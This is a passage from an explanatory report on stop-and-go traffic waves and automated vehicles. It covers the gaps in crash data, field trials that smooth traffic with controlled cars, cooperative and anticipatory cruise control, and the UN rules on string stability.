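When an automated vehicle brakes for a hazard that isn't there, the disturbance can grow as it travels back through traffic until two human drivers collide. Waymo's comparison would leave out such a crash because it counts only those in which another vehicle or object touched the Waymo. Police data count human drivers' crashes the same way, so the rule is fair to both sides, but it excludes the kind of collision that string instability would be expected to cause.

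### Why the reports cannot show oscillation

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026) reproduces the text of a typical report, which Waymo filed in September 2026. At 3:46 a.m., a Waymo was stopped at a red light in a left-turn lane in Atlanta when a car moved into the lane and hit it from behind. A passenger in the Waymo reported a moderate injury. The text omits both cars' speeds over the minute before the crash, the distance between them and how much other traffic there was. The federal reports give the automated car's speed just before the crash, but a single speed cannot show an oscillation that takes 27 seconds.

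Waymo's sensors evidently record much more than its published crash counts include. The company uses the sensor measurements to estimate how much each collision changed the vehicles' speeds, and the estimated change was under 1 mph in 41 percent of its reported collisions. It does not publish the speed records with the crash counts.

The comparison lacks data on traffic density for both automated cars and human drivers, so automated cars could be safer than human drivers overall but less safe in queues. Wiacek's analysts could sometimes tell from a report that the automated car had been in a traffic jam, but to calculate a crash rate they would also need to know how many miles automated cars and human drivers each drove in jams. Waymo's adjustment for location captures some of the effect of density, because crowded parts of a city tend to have higher crash rates, but it uses annual average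 traffic data, which do not separate rush hour from the middle of the night.

Driverless Waymos did not use freeways during the IIHS study, although 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same areas happened on them. Waymo now has some freeway miles but says there are too few for a statistical comparison, so its published benchmark covers only surface streets. Both sets of figures therefore omit the freeway conditions in which the platoon tests found the clearest wave growth and in which a driver could meet the back of a wave at high speed.

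The rates also cover only one company. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other operators are not required to publish their driverless mileage and do not. Waymo's future figures may be less informative about minor collisions. A June 2025 amendment to the federal reporting rules raised the damage threshold, so companies no longer have to report many of them.

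Crash records are even sparser for driver assistance. Federal reporting rules cover systems that control both steering and speed, but not ACC on its own, which controls only speed. A manufacturer therefore does not have to report a crash in which a driver using only ACC hits the car ahead. Most of the platoon tests that found growing oscillations used ACC.

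## Trials and rules meant to damp oscillation

Trials can provide more direct evidence than crash reports on whether oscillation leads to collisions, because researchers can deliberately smooth the traffic and see whether cars then have fewer close calls. A drop would support a causal link.

### One steady car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the ring-road experiment in which human drivers had produced a stop-and-go wave without any outside trigger. They put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track and controlled the speed of only one. They asked the other drivers to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap that opened, so that nobody would deliberately smooth out the waves.

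Waves appeared in every run within three minutes. The controlled car then targeted the average speed of the traffic instead of matching the speed of the car ahead. It let a gap open when the car ahead accelerated away, then closed the gap instead of braking when that car slowed again.

The researchers tested this strategy in three ways. In the first, software held a speed they chose, and in the second, a trained driver did the same. In the third, software estimated the average speed from the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds. Each cell below gives the value during the waves, then in the best period under control.

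| | Software, chosen speed | Trained driver, chosen speed | Software, estimated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Hard brakes per vehicle per km | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Flow (vehicles per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

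The controlled car clearly calmed the traffic, because waves returned when the researchers changed how it was driven. In the first run, this happened when they raised its chosen speed to 8 metres per second, faster than the traffic could go, and again when a person resumed normal driving.

The first run, though, compares only 47 seconds of waves with 55 seconds of control, so the braking rates correspond to about 53 hard brakes among 21 cars during the waves and one during control. The researchers based the threshold for a hard brake on the typical variation in deceleration during the waves, so many of the 53 were probably not dangerous.

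Hard braking was the trial's closest measure of safety. The researchers did not report time-to-collision (TTC) or how close the cars came to each other. In the first run, the software would let the car come within 6 metres of a leader moving at the same speed before it slowed, which is a time gap of only 0.8 seconds at 7.5 metres per second. In their review, Korbmacher and colleagues describe the car as using ACC with a long time gap, but it did not keep adjusting to its leader as ACC would have.

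Giammarino, Baldi and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic Flow on a Ring with a Single Autonomous Vehicle*, analysed why one automated car can be enough to damp oscillation. On a ring road, a disturbance returns to the car that started it. It dies out if it is smaller after each full lap, even if most of the cars enlarge it.

If each of 20 human drivers enlarges an oscillation by 5 percent, it is 2.65 times its original size when it reaches the controlled car. The ring settles if that car passes on less than 38 percent of the enlarged oscillation. With 100 human drivers, the car would have to pass on less than 1 percent. Giammarino and colleagues also conclude that damping every oscillation takes a larger share of controlled cars.

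### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, CIRCLES, a consortium of American universities and other partners, took the idea to a motorway, where there are other lanes and traffic doesn't loop back. It put 100 cars into live traffic near Nashville, as Ameli, Work and colleagues (2024) describe in *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium*. In 97 of the cars, the consortium's software only changed the speed and gap settings of the factory ACC, so the manufacturer's system still controlled following and braking.

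CIRCLES's *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* gives the trial two objectives, saving fuel and increasing flow at bottlenecks, and does not include safety. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, report an estimated 12 to 16 percent cut in carbon dioxide from the field data. According to Vanderbilt University's *Real World Research* (2023), preliminary results suggested that one equipped car could influence up to 20 cars around it.

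Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, studied one of the 100 cars in detail. It was a Toyota RAV4 with its own controller, driving in the third of four lanes during the morning rush hour. The software calculated three accelerations and used the lowest:

- one that would still let the car stop safely if its leader braked as hard as it could
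- one that moved the car towards a smooth target speed
- one that anticipated what the leader would do next.

A network of 276 roadside cameras recorded the surrounding traffic as the car met a wave. The variance of speed was 52 percent lower among vehicles up to 400 metres behind the car than among those up to 1,400 metres ahead. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical departure from average speed was only about 31 percent lower, at 3.1 metres per second behind the car and 4.4 ahead.

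The variance was 22 percent lower over the first 1,000 metres behind the car but 5 percent higher over the first 1,400 metres. The paper's introduction gives a 50 percent reduction over the same 1,400 metres, which the detailed results contradict. The drivers behind the car were still string unstable, so a new oscillation grew once they were far enough from it.

This result comes from one car and one wave, and traffic ahead of the car may have differed from traffic behind it for other reasons. That is less likely because the wave continued through the leftmost lane, which had no automated car.

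Hayat and colleagues expected smoother traffic to be safer, but the outcome they measured was speed variance. The controller could switch itself off when another car cut in closely or the leader braked very hard. The driver then took over until the gap was suitable again, and so handled the moments most likely to end in a collision. Several times the car's sensor also lost track of the vehicle ahead, which can make the software greatly overestimate the gap.

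The five-day trial was too short to settle the question by counting collisions. Americans have roughly one police-reported rear-end crash for every 1.8 million miles they drive. If each of the 100 cars had covered 100 miles a day and smoothed the driving of 20 others, the trial would have affected about a million miles of driving, too few to expect even one crash.

### Simulated safety on a calmer ring

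*CARL* (2024) trained controllers for cars on a simulated ring road with 85 vehicles per kilometre, one version for efficiency and one for safety. With the safety version, time to collision (TTC) stayed above 4 seconds whatever the share of controlled cars. When 5 percent of the cars were controlled, the braking needed to avoid a crash (DRAC) was 80 percent lower than with simulated human drivers alone.

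This supports a link between oscillation and close approaches, but part of the link follows from how the measures work. DRAC depends on the square of the closing speed, so at the same gap, a 55 percent fall in closing speed is enough to cut DRAC by 80 percent. Anything that evens out speeds will lower it. The simulated human drivers also followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which allows harder braking than any real car can achieve.

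The safety version was also slower. While it was calming the traffic, the average speed was 3.5 metres per second, compared with 4.4 for the efficiency version and 4.9 for an earlier controller.

### Reacting to the second car ahead

Multianticipation means responding to the second car ahead as well as the first. A driver does this by watching brake lights through the next car's windows, and the production Tesla described earlier does it with radar.

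Donà, Mattas and Ciuffo (2022), in *Experimental Investigation of the Multianticipation Mechanism*, tested a commercial car with Level 2 assistance. The shortest time to collision was twice as long when the car responded to the second vehicle ahead as when it did not, but string stability improved by only about 10 percent. The 2024 journal version, which has the same title, gives the same figures.

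The oscillation hardly changed, but safety improved a great deal, probably because the car got an earlier warning. If the middle car responds 2 seconds late at 110 km/h, a follower that can see past it gains up to 2 seconds, in which it would travel about 61 metres. That extra time helps in a single hard stop whether or not anything is oscillating. The test is therefore good evidence for early warning but only weak evidence that oscillation causes collisions.

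It also involved only one car model. Simulations by Treiber and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer might get more stability from the feature by tuning it for smooth traffic as well as safety.

### Cars that communicate

In cooperative ACC, each car broadcasts its own motion by radio, usually including its acceleration, and the car behind uses this information directly. Ordinary ACC can respond only after the leader's braking has produced a difference in speed. If the leader brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the difference is only 1 metre per second after half a second, and the example controller from the theory section would by then be braking at about 0.5 metres per second squared.

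The effect on stability is easy to calculate if the message arrives instantly. Add a third term to the ACC rule, kf × the leader's acceleration. The string-stability condition then changes from b² − c² ≥ 2a to

b² − c² ≥ 2a × (1 − kf)

The example controller was string unstable at a time gap of 1.2 seconds. Setting kf to at least 0.35, which means passing on about a third of the leader's acceleration, makes it string stable without changing the gap or the other gains. Delayed or lost messages would reduce the benefit.

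Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that cooperative ACC is the most effective solution in theory, but its widespread use in the near future is uncertain. *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism* describes market adoption of connected cars as struggling. A likely reason is that the feature does nothing unless the car ahead has it too. If one car in ten had a compatible radio, a buyer would be following another equipped car only about a tenth of the time, and only one pair of neighbouring cars in a hundred could communicate. Radar works behind any car, so multianticipation is much easier to sell.

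### Slowing early to absorb a jam

In jam-absorption driving, one car slows down well before it reaches a stop-and-go wave and arrives just as the wave is clearing. Because no more cars join the wave, it dies out. Stern and colleagues describe a closed-course test in which the first of five cars slowed as if passing through a wave. The third car had left a large gap in advance and could keep its speed, so the slowdown went no further.

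*Transforming Police-Car Swerving for Mitigating Isolated Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (He, 2026) adapts a maneuver from footage of a Californian police car that wove across every lane to slow the traffic behind it. In the proposed method, one dedicated vehicle joins the road when two roadside detectors pick up an approaching wave. A formula sets where the vehicle should slow down and where it should stop holding traffic back. In simulation, the wave ended without starting a second one.

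He's geometry gives the size of the manoeuvre. Suppose traffic travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) meets a wave that moves backwards at 5 metres per second, takes a minute to pass any fixed point, and contains cars moving at 2 metres per second.

| | Absorbing car at 15 m/s | Absorbing car at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance it drives slowly | 1.5 km | 0.7 km |
| Time it drives slowly | 99 s | 66 s |
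| Largest extra gap in front of it | 560 m | 340 m |
| Braking that a driver 100 m behind needs | 0.5 m/s² | 1.1 m/s² |

Without the absorbing car, a driver who first reacts 100 metres from the back of the wave needs to brake at about 2.6 metres per second squared. By this rough estimate, absorbing the jam reduces the braking by 60 to 80 percent because it removes a sudden drop in speed.

A slower absorbing car needs less room, but slowing traffic too much can start a new wave. He therefore requires the car to stay above the speed at which dense traffic becomes unstable, and acknowledges that this speed is very hard to determine on a real road. Ending the manoeuvre too early or too late can also create a safety risk or waste time. He notes that controlled cars are still rarely used to manage real traffic in this way.

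### What longer gaps and quicker responses cost

Most of these remedies require extra space ahead of the vehicle. Ji and colleagues note that the gap needed to absorb a wave can reach 0.2 miles (320 metres). In earlier field experiments, large gaps encouraged cut-ins and led impatient drivers to tailgate, and both behaviors can lead to rear-end collisions.

An ordinary gap can shrink abruptly when another car cuts in. At 25 metres per second, a 2-second gap is 50 metres. If a 5-metre-long car moves into the middle of it, the gap falls to 22.5 metres, or 0.9 seconds.

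Longer gaps also mean that fewer cars fit through. Take cars 5 metres long that stop 2 metres apart and travel at 25 metres per second:

- With a time gap of 1.2 seconds, a lane can carry about 2,430 cars an hour.
- At 1.8 seconds, where the example controller becomes string stable if it responds instantly, the figure is about 1,730.
- At 2.8 seconds, which the same controller needs once it has a realistic delay, the figure is about 1,170, less than half the first.

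Real traffic doesn't always lose this much capacity, because waves also reduce it. In two of the three ring runs, flow rose when the waves disappeared. In a simulation in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), controlling 4 percent of cars on a drive with many waves cut energy use by over 15 percent and throughput by 5 percent. Allowing larger gaps saved more energy. Using nine weeks of traffic data from Interstate 24, Ji and colleagues calculated that smoothing could cut carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars by about 10 to 14 percent even if no car dropped more than 0.1 miles behind its original path.

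A manufacturer can keep the same following gap and make the car respond more strongly, but this makes the ride less comfortable. At a gap of 1.2 seconds, the example controller becomes string stable if its gain on relative speed rises from 0.5 to about 0.79. When the leader suddenly slows by 2 metres per second, the car then starts braking at 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 1. A gain of 0.79 is above the realistic range for production cars, and any delay would raise the required gain further or make string stability impossible at that gap.

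### What the rules require

Montanino and colleagues write that the ten-car test in Hungary prompted discussion that led to Amendment 4 to UN Regulation 157, which in 2023 made string stability a requirement for automated lane keeping systems. These Level 3 systems drive the car within its lane on motorways, and the person at the wheel must be ready to take over when asked.

The requirement's effect depends on the test disturbance, which a car must pass on without amplifying. A gentle test would approve metastable cars, which damp small disturbances but amplify large ones, and a short test would not detect the slowest oscillations.

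Regulation 157 does not cover ACC or driverless cars. Ciuffo and colleagues had tested ACC cars, so the requirements they proposed would make ACC string stable. Since 2024, UN Regulation 171 has covered assistance that both steers and controls speed. Under that rule, the person is the driver, and the system must check that they are paying attention. The rule does not cover ACC on its own, because ACC does not steer.

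ISO 15622, the industry standard for ACC, permits time gaps as short as 0.8 seconds, which is too short for the usual ACC control rule to be string stable with realistic gains. The German motoring club ADAC recommends 1.8 seconds, but drivers choose the setting.

The UN rules do not cover American cars, including the Waymos in the crash data and the ACC cars in the American platoon test, because the United States has not joined the agreement under which countries apply them. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards instead. The 2023 amendment also does not change the string-unstable ACC cars already on the road in Europe.
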